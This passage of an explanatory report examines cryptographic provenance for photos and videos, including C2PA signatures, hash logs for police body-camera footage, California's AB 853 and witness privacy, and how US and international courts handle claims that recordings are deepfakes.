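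Revoking certificates does not fully fix this. C2PA's time stamps let a checker accept an old signature if the certificate was valid when the camera signed. This works well when a certificate expires, but after a flaw like Nikon's, a forgery made before anyone noticed the flaw would also have a time stamp from when the certificate was valid. Rejecting everything the affected cameras ever signed would exclude the forgeries, but also honest photographers' pictures.

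### Signatures that have to last

Evidence against officials may be needed for decades, but certificates expire sooner. ONVIF advises checking whether an expired certificate was valid on the date the video was supposedly recorded. This is reasonable for authentic files, but somebody who stole an old key could choose any date on which the certificate was valid. A time stamp from an outside service prevents this, because the thief cannot get a backdated stamp.

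Time stamps are signatures too, though, and all signatures depend on mathematical problems too hard for a forger to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind most of today's signatures, so cryptographers have designed post-quantum methods to withstand it.

C2PA's signatures are among those at risk because its system is built from existing technologies. C2PA (2025) says it prefers established ones, and its guide compares the trust model to the one behind secure websites. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature method, once commonly used cryptographic software supports it reliably. Existing cameras may be harder to change. Under ONVIF's specification, the camera chooses the algorithms, and the viewer's software has to accept that choice.

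If somebody broke a signature method, signatures made before the break would become unreliable too. A forger could make a video in 2035, date it 2026 and sign it convincingly, so signatures would no longer distinguish genuine 2026 recordings from the forgery. C2PA writes that people can go on validating its signatures "indefinitely", which assumes that nobody breaks the method.

Archives can protect old recordings by having each file and its signature timestamped again with a newer method before the old one fails. The new timestamp shows that both existed while the old method was still secure. Publishing a recording's hash widely also works, as long as the hash method stays sound. A newspaper page from 2026 with a hash printed on it would be hard to forge in 2035, even if the signature method had since been broken.

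### The cost to unsigned recordings

As signing spreads, a recording without a signature may start to look suspicious. The size of this effect can be worked out if four quantities are known:

- *p*, the share of recordings that are fake
- *c*, the share of genuine recordings that carry a valid signature
- *s*, the share of fakes that a detector catches
- *f*, the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags

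Assume also that no fake has a valid signature. An unsigned recording that passes the detector is then genuine with probability

(1−p)(1−c)(1−f) / [(1−p)(1−c)(1−f) + p(1−s)]

If 100 of 1,000 recordings are fake, a detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings lets through 20 fakes and 855 genuine recordings. If nobody signs anything, a recording that passes is therefore genuine 98% of the time. If 90% of genuine recordings are signed and no fakes are, only 90 genuine recordings are left unsigned, and about 86 of them pass. The same 20 fakes still pass, so an unsigned recording that passes is genuine only 81% of the time, even though neither the recording nor the detector has changed.

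Real detectors can do far worse. The last column of this table uses the 1.4% detection rate that Liang and colleagues measured on widely shared fake crisis clips, and assumes no false alarms.

| Genuine recordings that are signed | Chance that an unsigned one is genuine, good detector | Same, detector that catches 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 90% |
| 50% | 96% | 82% |
| 90% | 81% | 48% |
| 99% | 30% | 8% |

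The penalty is small until most genuine recordings are signed, and then it grows quickly. Darapaneni and colleagues describe signing coverage in 2026 as low, so that point is still far off.

They use the same formula, with a detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings and catches either 70% or 90% of fakes. They find that with no signing and the weaker detector, credibility falls to 97% when one political recording in ten is fake and to 88% when three in ten are. The stronger detector keeps it at 96% when three in ten are fake. But with that same share of fakes, if 90% of genuine recordings are signed, the credibility of an unsigned recording falls to 69% even with the stronger detector. With the weaker detector it would be about 42%, so the recording would be more likely fake than real.

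Darapaneni and colleagues regard this fall in trust in unsigned recordings as "the mechanism by which provenance works". In their view, doubt about unsigned recordings penalizes campaigns that don't sign, so campaigns will sign everything they want people to believe. This makes sense for political parties, which can buy suitable cameras and plan ahead, but less sense for a passer-by with an old phone. C2PA says it does not intend to create a two-tier system, though its answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials is "Maybe". Dashti goes further and argues that a missing credential cannot be grounds for rejecting evidence that victims and witnesses in a conflict zone recorded on ordinary devices.

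The formula supports Dashti, provided *c* is the share of genuine recordings *of the same kind* that would have arrived with a signature. If 90% of press photographs are signed but almost no phone clips from Shiraz are, a missing signature is strong evidence against a supposed agency photograph but almost none against the Shiraz clip, whose probability of being genuine stays at 98%. An official who applies the national average signing rate to a protester's phone video is making a statistical error that most of the audience won't notice.

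The calculation also changes when platforms strip signatures from recordings. Suppose cameras sign 90% of genuine recordings but sharing strips three-quarters of those signatures. Then only 22.5% arrive signed, and an unsigned recording that passes the good detector is genuine 97% of the time. Stripping therefore protects witnesses whose recordings were never signed from suspicion, but it deprives everyone else of the benefit of signing.

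The assumption that no fake has a valid signature is the weakest one, as Nikon's camera showed. Suppose 5% of genuine recordings are signed and forgers get valid signatures on 1% of fakes. Of the 1,000 recordings, 45 genuine ones and one fake are then signed, so about 2% of signed recordings are fake. That is roughly the same share as among recordings that pass the good detector when nobody signs. If 90% of genuine recordings were signed, the same forgers would produce one signed fake among more than 800 signed recordings. These are averages, and somebody trying to frame or discredit a particular official would try harder to get a signature than the average forger.

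Darapaneni and colleagues caution that their model assumes voters revise their beliefs as the formula requires. They think most voters don't, and that the main harm comes from giving people an excuse to disbelieve genuine recordings. If so, an official's denial can work even when *c* is low, as long as the audience has heard that real videos come with signatures.

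## Who should sign recordings, keep them and be able to check them?

Doubt about unsigned recordings would matter less if every phone and camera signed its recordings, and some lawmakers want manufacturers to build in signing. Critics fear that the police could use a signature to find the person who filmed them, and that a government with its own keys could certify the footage that suits it and dismiss the rest. Witnesses' phones and official cameras may therefore need different rules.

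### California's law on cameras and phones

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires manufacturers of phones, cameras and voice recorders to make their devices embed a hidden record, by default, in what they capture. The rule covers devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. The record must give the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date, but need not include the owner's name or the location. Manufacturers must comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards.

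From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must also let users see whether a file carries provenance data, and must not knowingly strip digital signatures. These rules cover messaging services that let a user reach more than 100 people at once, so they could end much of the signature stripping that happens now. A company that breaks them faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation per day, but only government lawyers can sue for it.

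An earlier version of the bill would have required users to switch the provenance record on, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). By July the bill had it on by default, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). That version would have required manufacturers to tell people about the settings on first use, show an indicator when the device was adding provenance data, and let people opt out. It would also have barred platforms from keeping provenance data that identified a user.

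The enacted law includes none of these safeguards. It still requires manufacturers to give users "the option" of including the record, which implies that users can leave it out, but nobody has to tell them that.

The law also has a gap that could reveal a witness's identity. It defines a digital signature as something that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for a file, and it does not count information inside a signature as personal provenance data. If a phone put its owner's name in the signature, a platform that removed the signature to protect that person could break the law.

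California amended the same Act in September 2026 through SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026) but did not change the rules for cameras. AI companies must now offer a free tool for checking whether their systems made a file. The tool may show personal information only if the person concerned agreed after being warned that the information "cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation". Camera makers don't have to give that warning, although the people filming are more likely to need it.

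California plans to label AI content "fake", label much real content "real", and show the labels online, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The committee's analysis also describes how someone could abuse the "fake" label by feeding a genuine video into an AI system and getting it back unaltered except for an AI watermark. An official who wanted to disown a leaked clip could then point to the watermarked copy. The camera's record on the original would be good evidence that the clip was real, if the witness still had the original and could safely produce it.

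### Governments that sign their own footage

The US government once planned to authenticate its own material. President Joe Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to report on ways to authenticate, label and detect content, then write guidance on them. The White House budget office would then instruct agencies on labelling and authenticating what they published.

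The National Institute of Standards and Technology completed *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a review of the technical methods, that November. President Trump revoked the order two months later, on his first day back in office, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Under the original deadlines, the agencies' instructions were due in about June 2025.

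In the same month as the revocation, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding guidance on C2PA's Content Credentials. Edwards (2025) reported in *NSA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Content Credentials* that the NSA later removed its announcement, though the guidance stayed online.

NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) describes how an organisation can add credentials when a device captures the picture, during editing, or just before publication. The agencies behind it treat the choice as depending mainly on the organisation's equipment and software, but for official footage it also determines whom the signature helps.

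If a body camera signs footage as it records, an employee who leaks the original file also leaks the signature, and the police cannot easily call the footage fake. If a press office instead signs just before publication, only the version it chose to release has a signature, which makes a genuine leak look less credible. The NSA and its partners recommend signing "at the sensor level" for crime scene photographs and other evidence, which is also safer for the public.

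They also point out that when someone consistently signs their media, fakes of them become harder to pass off as genuine. But the same habit gives officials an excuse to deny a genuine recording, since a minister can say that the office signs everything and this clip isn't signed. The guidance warns that missing credentials should not automatically count against a recording.

Signing old files carries a different risk. The agencies suggest that organisations may add credentials to material already in their archives. The Justice Department could have signed the edited Epstein jail video this way in 2025, and every copy would have passed the check.

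In May 2025 the US embassy in Conakry, Guinea, began signing its images with Content Credentials and an invisible watermark, so that people can check images that appear to come from the embassy. *Safeguarding Public Trust Thanks to C2PA and Digital Watermarks* (2025) describes the system and comes from Digimarc, which supplied the watermark. The system can help Guineans reject a forged visa notice, but it would not help someone who disputed what an embassy camera had recorded, because the embassy chooses which images to mark. The embassy's practice also did not bind the rest of the government. In January 2026 the White House posted its altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong without a label.

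### Rules on keeping and releasing police video

A signature is useless once the file is gone, and the NSA and its partners acknowledge that credentials do not stop somebody from removing a recording from an archive. They advise organisations to keep originals in read-only storage, which prevents careless changes but leaves the organisation in control of it.

Some laws therefore set or recommend minimum periods for keeping footage. California's Penal Code requires police forces to consider, but not to adopt, a minimum of 60 days for ordinary body-camera footage and two years for footage of arrests, uses of force and incidents that lead to complaints. It also recommends permanently keeping the logs of who opened or deleted footage. Even a force that follows these recommendations may have deleted an ordinary recording by the time somebody complains on day 70.

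California has firmer rules on release. A 2018 law, AB 748, covers recordings of officers shooting at people or using force that kills or seriously injures someone. During an active investigation, police may withhold such a recording for up to 45 days if releasing it would substantially interfere with the investigation. They may extend this to a year if they show that release would still interfere, and after that they need clear and convincing evidence that it would. They may blur a recording to protect someone's privacy. If blurring isn't enough, they may withhold it from the public but must still give it to the person shown or that person's heirs.

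These deadlines deal with the argument that an investigation can justify indefinite secrecy. They help much less when the police say that no recording exists or that the released file is complete, because the police also keep the list of recordings.

### A log outside the agency's control

Outsiders could detect missing footage by checking a released video against a log of hashes. A body camera could compute a hash for every 30 seconds of video and immediately send it to a log run by an independent body, such as a court or a state auditor. A ten-minute recording would produce 20 entries. If the police later released the video without the three minutes between 4:00 and 7:00, anyone could hash it in 30-second pieces and compare the results with the log. The pieces would match entries 1 to 8 and 15 to 20, and the other six entries would have no matching footage.

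A cut that begins partway through a piece is just as easy to detect. It removes five whole pieces and damages one at each end, so seven log entries fail to match. Checking the log also exposes a clip that ends early, which ONVIF's signing method does not detect. If the clip stops three minutes early, six entries have no footage.

This works only if the log is outside the agency's control and each entry is made at the time of recording. If the police ran the log, they could hash the shortened video and replace the 20 entries with 14 new ones. If an auditor ran it but the police sent the hashes a week later, the police could cut the video first. The log should show when each entry arrived. Each entry should also include the hash of the previous one, so nobody can delete an entry without breaking the chain.

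People may not trust the auditor either. Each hour, the auditor could combine all the new entries into a single hash and publish it, and newspapers or opposition parties could save a copy. If somebody later rewrote an entry, the log would no longer match the published hash. Similarly, companies that issue website certificates already enter them in public logs, where outsiders can spot one that should not exist. Publishing only the combined hash also avoids revealing when each officer was filming, since that information could endanger undercover work.

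Storing the hashes is not a serious obstacle. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so a camera that adds one every 30 seconds produces 960 entries, or about 31 kilobytes, in an eight-hour shift. A thousand such cameras would produce about 31 megabytes a day, less than a few minutes of ordinary video.

There are harder practical problems:

- A camera in a basement may have no signal, so its entries arrive late. The delay may be innocent, but late entries prove less.
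- Blurring changes the hash. If police blur a child's face for two minutes, at least four entries will no longer match, and an outsider cannot tell this from tampering. Somebody independent has to compare the released video with the original.
- If an officer never switches the camera on, there are no hashes to log. Cameras could send a short "on duty, not recording" entry every 30 seconds, which would distinguish a camera that was off from a recording that somebody deleted.

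A log also can't restore lost footage. A log of the CIA's 92 interrogation tapes would have shown that the agency once had them, but nobody could have watched them after the agency destroyed them. For the most serious incidents, an independent custodian would need to hold a full copy of the footage.

A second copy creates another place from which footage of people's homes, injuries and children could leak. One solution is to encrypt the copy and divide the key between the police, a court and a civilian oversight body, so that any two of them can open it. The police could not block access alone, and the custodian could not browse the footage. The company that already stores the footage would be a poor custodian, because the police are its customers. A vendor's records are still better than none, as Axon's list of AI-written police reports in Frederick, Colorado, showed.

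One outside custodian is not enough if the state itself may attack the archive. Alimardani and Rigot recommend keeping copies in many places, as the Syrian Archive does with records of war crimes, so that evidence survives if somebody attacks a server or a platform removes its copy.

### When a signature endangers the witness

Being able to disown a recording can protect the person who made it. Suppose guards at a checkpoint find a video of a shooting on someone's phone. The owner might say a friend forwarded it, but that excuse fails if the phone signed the video and recorded the time and place. Iranian guards detained people over protest footage in January 2026, and signatures would have let them identify who had filmed it themselves.

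Signing can also expose people who post recordings anonymously. If a phone signs everything with the same key, police who seize it may be able to match it to every signed clip its owner has posted. Even the modest record that California requires could help them. If a clip gives the phone's model and the exact minute of filming, police can search street-camera footage from that minute for somebody holding up such a phone.

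Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which give witnesses control over identifying data. ProofMode computes a hash of a photograph or video and signs it, along with details such as the time, the location and nearby phone masts. It stores these details in separate files from the recording, so a witness can post a video publicly and send the details only to a lawyer. Tella encrypts recordings and keeps them in the app instead of the phone's normal gallery. Users can also disguise the app, for example as a calculator.

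Neither app protects a witness whom guards force to unlock everything, and guards who recognise the app may find it suspicious. It is safer to send the recording and its proof to somebody trusted, then delete both from the phone, but this is difficult when the government has shut down the internet. Alimardani and Rigot suggest device-to-device messaging apps such as Briar, which can pass messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. A witness who has no way to send the files must either keep carrying them or delete them.

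The proposals give control to very different people:

| Scheme | Who holds the signing key | Who holds the original | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in private phones and cameras | The device, usually under a certificate that its maker arranges | Whoever filmed | Anyone who gets a signed copy |
| Signing at publication, as at the Conakry embassy | The agency or its supplier | The agency | Anyone, but only for what the agency releases |
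| Signing inside police cameras | The camera, under the maker's or the force's certificate | The police | Anyone who gets a signed clip, released or leaked |
| Outside log of hashes | None needed | The police, or also a custodian | Anyone who has the footage and access to the log |
| ProofMode | The witness | The witness, or somebody the witness trusts | Whoever receives the proof files |

### Criticisms of C2PA, and the replies

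WITNESS criticises provenance systems but also helps develop technical standards for them within C2PA. It argues that individual witnesses cannot keep evidence credible without shared infrastructure. Its director, Sam Gregory, has long argued that provenance should record how something was made, not who made it. Alimardani and Rigot want provenance built into capture by default, and they also defend anonymity online. These aims are compatible only if the default record does not identify the person filming.

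C2PA's defenders can reply that its standard already allows this, since adoption is voluntary, the core standard does not cover the user's identity, and an organisation can remove sensitive details before publishing a file. But removing details before publication does not help a witness stopped at a checkpoint with the full record still on their phone. An open standard also can't stop a government from requiring every phone sold in its country to add the owner's registered name to each signature.

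In August 2025, Pfefferkorn also objected that industry controls the standard, a common worry, and that the cameras using it were so expensive that mostly professionals would own them. Google weakened the point about cost later that month when it released the Pixel 10, a phone that attaches Content Credentials to the pictures its camera app takes. Google says the phone uses each signing key for only one picture, so that nobody can link two pictures by their keys. This is good protection against a seized phone exposing its owner's older posts, but it doesn't help if the picture itself is still on the phone.

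The worry about industry control is harder to dismiss. In early 2025 C2PA's steering committee included Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the BBC. C2PA's supporters point out that anyone may use the specification for free, but this does not guarantee that checking software will trust a user's signature. According to the NSA and its partners, an early flaw led checking software to trust certificates that signers had issued to themselves. C2PA fixed this with its trust list.

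The fix was necessary, since any forger could have exploited the flaw. It also means that if a small app for witnesses creates its own keys on the phone, checking software will mark its signatures as untrusted. The developers would need a certificate from a recognised authority. *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes the conformance programme that C2PA runs for developers who want their products to join its system. A body led mostly by large companies therefore has considerable influence over whose recordings pass the check.

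The privacy objections are much weaker for police cameras. Police may have good reason to hide an officer's name from the public, but an officer on duty has no similar claim to keep the time and place of a recording from a court. A legislature could therefore require official cameras to sign at capture and send hashes to an outside log, while giving owners of private phones a free and clearly explained choice. California's law, by contrast, defines recording devices broadly enough to include new body cameras but puts the duties on manufacturers, so a police force may still switch the record off. A witness who buys a new phone in 2028 will have the record on by default, and may never learn that it is there.

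## What should a court require before it accepts or rejects a recording?

Even if every new camera signed its recordings, judges would still be ruling on unsigned clips for years. They need rules on how much the party offering a recording must show, and how much the other side must show before anyone has to pay for testing.

### The ordinary American test

In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence only requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The judge doesn't decide whether a recording is genuine. If somebody who watched an arrest testifies that a video shows it accurately, the judge will normally admit the video, and the other side can tell the jury why it might be fake.

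Official records can be easier to authenticate. Under Rule 902, sealed and signed public records need no witness, and a written certificate can authenticate the output of a computer system. A police force may therefore be able to authenticate its own camera footage with a certificate, while a passer-by usually has to come to court to testify about theirs.

The system assumes that people in the courtroom can tell real recordings from fake ones, or at least know when they can't. Henry Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier question this in an article described in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The 2026 viewing and listening tests described earlier support their doubts.

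Judges have nonetheless been unreceptive to claims of fakery made without evidence. In March 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US courts, published a survey of federal judges. An objection based only on the word "deepfake" would fail in most of their courtrooms, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage, as Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*.

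The Iowa Supreme Court went further in *State v. Amyda*, a sexual abuse case in which police never found the device that made the video or traced the file's history. The victim had slept through the abuse and could not testify to having seen it. But she recognised her bedroom, her clothes and a tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court held that this was enough to admit the video. The defence had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*).

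### Matter of M.S. (M.H.)

New York's highest court reached the opposite result in February 2026. FBI agents investigating the trade in child abuse images had searched the computer of a man in Syracuse, whom the court calls B.W. He told an agent that he had been hacking into security cameras. His computer held three clips, time-stamped summer 2019, that appeared to show a man sexually abusing his partner's 14-year-old daughter in the family's living room.

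Erie County brought child-protection cases against the man and against the girl's mother, whom it accused of failing to protect her. The clips were the county's only evidence of abuse. The girl had tearfully denied the abuse in an interview, but the trial judge did not believe the denial. Neither adult testified. The judge admitted the clips after hearing from the FBI agent who found them and a state investigator who had seen the living room. The mother had also identified her partner and daughter in still images from the clips.

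The Court of Appeals reversed the finding against the mother and dismissed the case. The state's chief judge, Wilson (2026), in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, relied on a 1999 decision, *People v. Patterson*, about a shop's surveillance tape of a robbery. Under *Patterson*, a video needs testimony from somebody who saw the events, somebody who operated, installed or maintained the camera, or somebody who can otherwise establish that it truly shows what was in front of the lens. Wilson listed what the county lacked:

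- Nobody who had seen the events or run the camera testified. The hacker didn't testify either, so the court had his story only second-hand, from the agent.
- The hacker had cut the clips from a longer feed that nobody recovered, and he had not explained what he left out.
- About two and a half years passed between the hacking and the FBI's search. In *Patterson* the gap was two weeks, and the tape still failed.
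- The agent said that he had noticed nothing to suggest tampering, but the county never asked whether he had looked for it or showed that he knew how to.

The county had also shown that the living room matched the one in the clips. Wilson gave this little weight, because most fake videos reuse real places and people and change only the part that matters. He did not find that the clips were fake. He wrote that the county might have authenticated them properly, and that this would not have required the girl to testify.

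Two judges wrote dissents. Judge Troutman pointed out that nobody had mentioned deepfakes at the trial, where the mother's lawyer said only that the video might be "heavily altered". She feared that any opponent could now suggest a deepfake without evidence and leave the other side to disprove it. She also asked whether there were enough experts to testify in every such case. Judge Singas argued that in 2022 nobody could have faked such footage convincingly. She also noted that police found objects from the clips in a locked bedroom that had no camera, so a forger would have needed to know about them.

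The dissenters have the better argument about the facts, since a forgery would have required both implausible technology and implausible luck. Still, the county could probably have met the majority's standard with modest effort. Police had seized the man's computers and cameras, but the county offered no evidence from them and did not ask its own witness what he had checked. If a court excuses such gaps because a video looks convincing, it will have trouble rejecting a convincing fake.

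*Amyda* and *M.S.* differ on how much matching details prove. The Iowa court treated them as good evidence, while the New York court thought that AI had made such matches less reliable. The rulings don't directly conflict, though, because in Iowa the person in the video testified. In response to *M.S.*, Lexipol, which supplies policies and training to American police forces, advised officers to be ready to prove where a video came from and what happened to it before it reached court.

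### The draft federal rules

The committee that proposes changes to the federal rules of evidence has studied AI for three years. In May 2026 its chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that members agree nobody should get an inquiry merely by calling an item a deepfake. They also agree that if somebody produces real evidence of fakery, the court should apply a stricter test than usual (Furman, 2026).

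The working draft of Rule 901(c) has two steps. First, a party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item would have to present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If it did, the party offering the item would have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic. A witness who vouched for the item would not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because an honest witness can mistake a deepfake for the real thing. The challenger would also have to give notice before trial, unless the judge allowed otherwise.

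The draft would move the decision on a seriously disputed recording from the jury to the judge. It covers only generative AI, so it would not help someone who says police trimmed a video. The committee has asked whether to extend the rule to all AI, but that would still not cover a cut made without AI. Rule 106 already lets a party demand that the rest of a recording be played at the same time, if the rest still exists and someone admits to having it.

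The committee also considered juries that have come to doubt everything. It noted in its commentary that judges can already exclude general demonstrations of how easy it is to fake recordings, and can stop lawyers from alleging fakery without evidence. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence because the defence lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without any basis.

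The committee decided not to propose the rule yet, mainly because courts have seen few disputes of this kind. In the Federal Judicial Center's survey, only 15 of 931 judges, or 1.6%, said they had dealt with a deepfake issue. The committee plans to keep a finished draft ready because technology changes quickly and federal rule-making is slow. OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could make it harder for American courts to establish what is genuine, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026).

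A low count of disputes is weak evidence that fakes are rare, because nobody disputes a fake that goes unnoticed. For example, an informant in Texas gave the federal government fabricated recordings, and a grand jury relied on them to indict someone. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that nobody has established whether the informant used AI, and that nothing on the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fake. The rule-makers heard of the case because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

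Draft Rule 901(c) might not have helped that defendant. A falsely accused person knows the recorded event did not happen, but may have no evidence of how the informant made the recording.

The other proposal, Rule 707, deals with evidence that everyone agrees a machine produced, such as a facial recognition match. An expert who relies on such a result must show that the method is reliable, but an ordinary witness who only ran the software may not have to. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No current rule squarely prevents such testimony, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

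Rule 707 also affects disputes over fakes, because a detector's score is an opinion generated by a machine. The committee published the rule for comment in August 2025. Some commenters thought it was premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors were already using machine-generated evidence without experts. Most commenters found the phrase "machine-generated" too broad. In May the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert in most cases, but it did not publish the new version.

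Neither draft was close to adoption by early December 2026. The committee scheduled an October symposium to ask experts whether either rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. The committee that oversees all federal rule-making next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*.

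Louisiana went ahead with a law in 2025 that requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. They can be sanctioned if they offer evidence that they knew, or should have known, was false or artificially manipulated and don't disclose this. The law avoids having to define a deepfake and makes the person closest to the file check it first. But the duty concerns offering evidence, so it does little about a lawyer who calls a genuine recording fake. It is also part of the state's code of civil procedure, so it is more relevant to a lawsuit against the police than to a prosecution.

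### Dashti's three stages

Dashti addresses the false denial more directly, in a framework for the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Its judges have not yet had to decide a fully argued claim that a recording is AI-made. They have already relied on social media videos, though, as when they issued a warrant in 2017 for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli over alleged executions. Dashti proposes that judges handle a disputed recording in three stages:

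1. The party offering the recording explains what it is, where it came from and how somebody preserved it. A recording of a commander ordering a crime needs a fuller explanation than a background picture.
2. The party objecting gives a concrete reason to doubt this particular recording, such as conflicting versions, inconsistent metadata or unexplained editing. "Videos can be deepfaked" is not enough, and neither is a missing digital credential or a screenshot of a detector's score.
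3. The judges choose a response that fits the importance of the recording and the seriousness of the doubt. They can order one side to hand over files, hear limited expert evidence, give the recording less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

For the al-Werfalli videos, prosecutors would have to show when each was first uploaded, how investigators saved it and where it was filmed. The defence could not simply argue that execution videos can be faked. If the defence found two versions of a video with different soundtracks, the judges might order the release of the collection records or ask an expert to examine the sound.

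Dashti also proposes that judges state whether an objection affects a recording's admission, its weight or only what the parties must disclose. A court could then reject a vague objection but still let the accused argue at the end of the trial that the recording proves little.

### Who carries the burden when the original is missing?

The ICC's founding treaty forbids judges to reverse the burden of proof or impose on an accused person "any onus of rebuttal". A rule that makes the accused explain why a video may be fake looks close to that. Dashti argues that it is different for four reasons:

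- The judges are deciding only whether to examine an exhibit more closely, and not whether the accused is guilty.
- The accused has to give a reason, but doesn't have to prove it.
- If the reason is too weak, the prosecution must still prove its case, and the defence can still attack the video.
- Prosecutors who call a defence video fake have to meet the same requirement.

Dashti compares this with alibis. The ICC already requires the defence to give notice of an alibi, and this doesn't oblige the accused to prove innocence. The comparison is imperfect, as Dashti partly concedes, because an alibi is a defence and not an exhibit. An accused person also knows where he was, but may not know how a false recording was made.

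Suppose prosecutors play a phone call in which a commander orders a killing, and he says he never spoke the words. The prosecutors have the original file, and he has only a compressed copy. Compression may have removed any sign of a splice or a cloned voice, and the metadata that could contradict the prosecutors' story is in their file. If the judges demanded a concrete reason to doubt the recording at this point, he would be unable to give one, whether or not the recording was genuine. He would carry a burden in practice, even though the formal burden of proof remained with the prosecutors.

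Dashti anticipates this and says judges should consider ordering disclosure or inspection before they reject an objection as too vague. Judges should also accept a weaker reason when the objector cannot get access to the material. The argument holds if judges actually use these safeguards. In Sheikh Hasina's trial, by contrast, the judges faulted the defence for giving no grounds, although the state held the recordings.

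The case is harder when no party can produce the original, perhaps because an intelligence agency refuses to hand it over or the phone has been lost. Disclosure cannot help the commander then. Dashti lists a missing original among the concrete reasons for doubt, so the commander would get the closer examination. But most videos from a war zone reach investigators through messaging apps, without their originals, so nearly all could qualify. Requiring a reason would then screen out few objections, and courts would depend mostly on how judges chose to respond. Judges could closely examine a lone recording on which a conviction depends and spend little time on one that several witnesses confirm.

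Draft Rule 901(c) would require much more from the person objecting than Dashti does. They would need evidence from which a reasonable person could find that AI had fabricated the item, while Dashti requires only a reason to investigate. The draft also does not lower this requirement when the other side holds the file. If the commander were on trial in an American federal court under that rule, he would depend on the separate rules that let defendants inspect the prosecution's evidence.

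### One arrest, two recordings

Suppose police arrest a man outside a bar at night, and an officer's body camera and a passer-by's phone both film the arrest. The man is then involved in two court cases, and in each, one side says the other's video is fake.

Suppose prosecutors charge a man with assaulting a police officer and offer a body-camera clip in which he throws a punch. He says that someone added the punch. The judge admits the clip under Rule 901(a) after the officer testifies that it is accurate. The man's lawyer has only an exported copy, while the police or the company that stores their footage has the original and the log of everyone who opened it.

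The police could quickly compare the clip with the original and read the log. Without the original and the log, the man must pay an examiner to search a copy for traces of editing, which costs more and is less conclusive. A federal judge can fund an examiner for a defendant who cannot afford one, but the lawyer must first explain why the case needs it. Under draft Rule 901(c), the man would also have to produce evidence of fabrication before the prosecutors had to do anything more. He could testify that he never threw the punch, but it isn't clear that a denial would be enough, and he would face cross-examination.

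Under Dashti's approach, the man's lack of access would be a reason to ask less of him, and the judge could order the police to produce the original and the log. Most claims like his are probably false, and this check would resolve them with little effort. It would not catch a forger inside the department who could also alter the log, so a log of hashes kept outside the department would be valuable.

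A man sues a city over his arrest and offers a bystander's phone video that shows an officer hitting him as he lies still. The city says AI generated it. The bystander has the original unless police took the phone. If the bystander testifies to having filmed the arrest, that satisfies the authentication requirement of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), and a judge can stop the city's lawyers from claiming without evidence that the video is fake.

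The city can afford to look for some evidence, however. Its lawyers might run the clip through several detectors and report only the one that labels it fake. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) shows how misleading that would be. Ali tested four detectors and a watermark checker on 200 AI-generated images and 200 genuine photographs. Of the genuine photographs, 28% were flagged by at least one of the five tools. When Ali required any two tools to agree, that fell to 2%, and the tools still caught 91.5% of the AI images.

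If one in ten disputed images were fake, a flag from any one of the five detectors would be right only 28% of the time, while flags from two would be right about 84% of the time. These were still images from a single generator, and detectors do much worse on compressed video, so a court should expect worse results from a phone clip. Because a single flag is so much less reliable than two, a judge should make a party disclose every detector it tried. Dashti would also require the party to identify the exact file, the software version, and the software's error rates on similar material.

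If the judge accepted the city's evidence under draft Rule 901(c), the man would have to show that the clip was more likely than not authentic. The passer-by's word would not ordinarily be enough. The man would need to pay an examiner, who would probably want the passer-by's phone and everything on it, and a frightened witness might refuse to hand it over.

| | Police video, challenged by the defendant | Bystander's video, challenged by the city |
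|---|---|---|
| Who holds the original | The police or their supplier | The passer-by, unless police took the phone |
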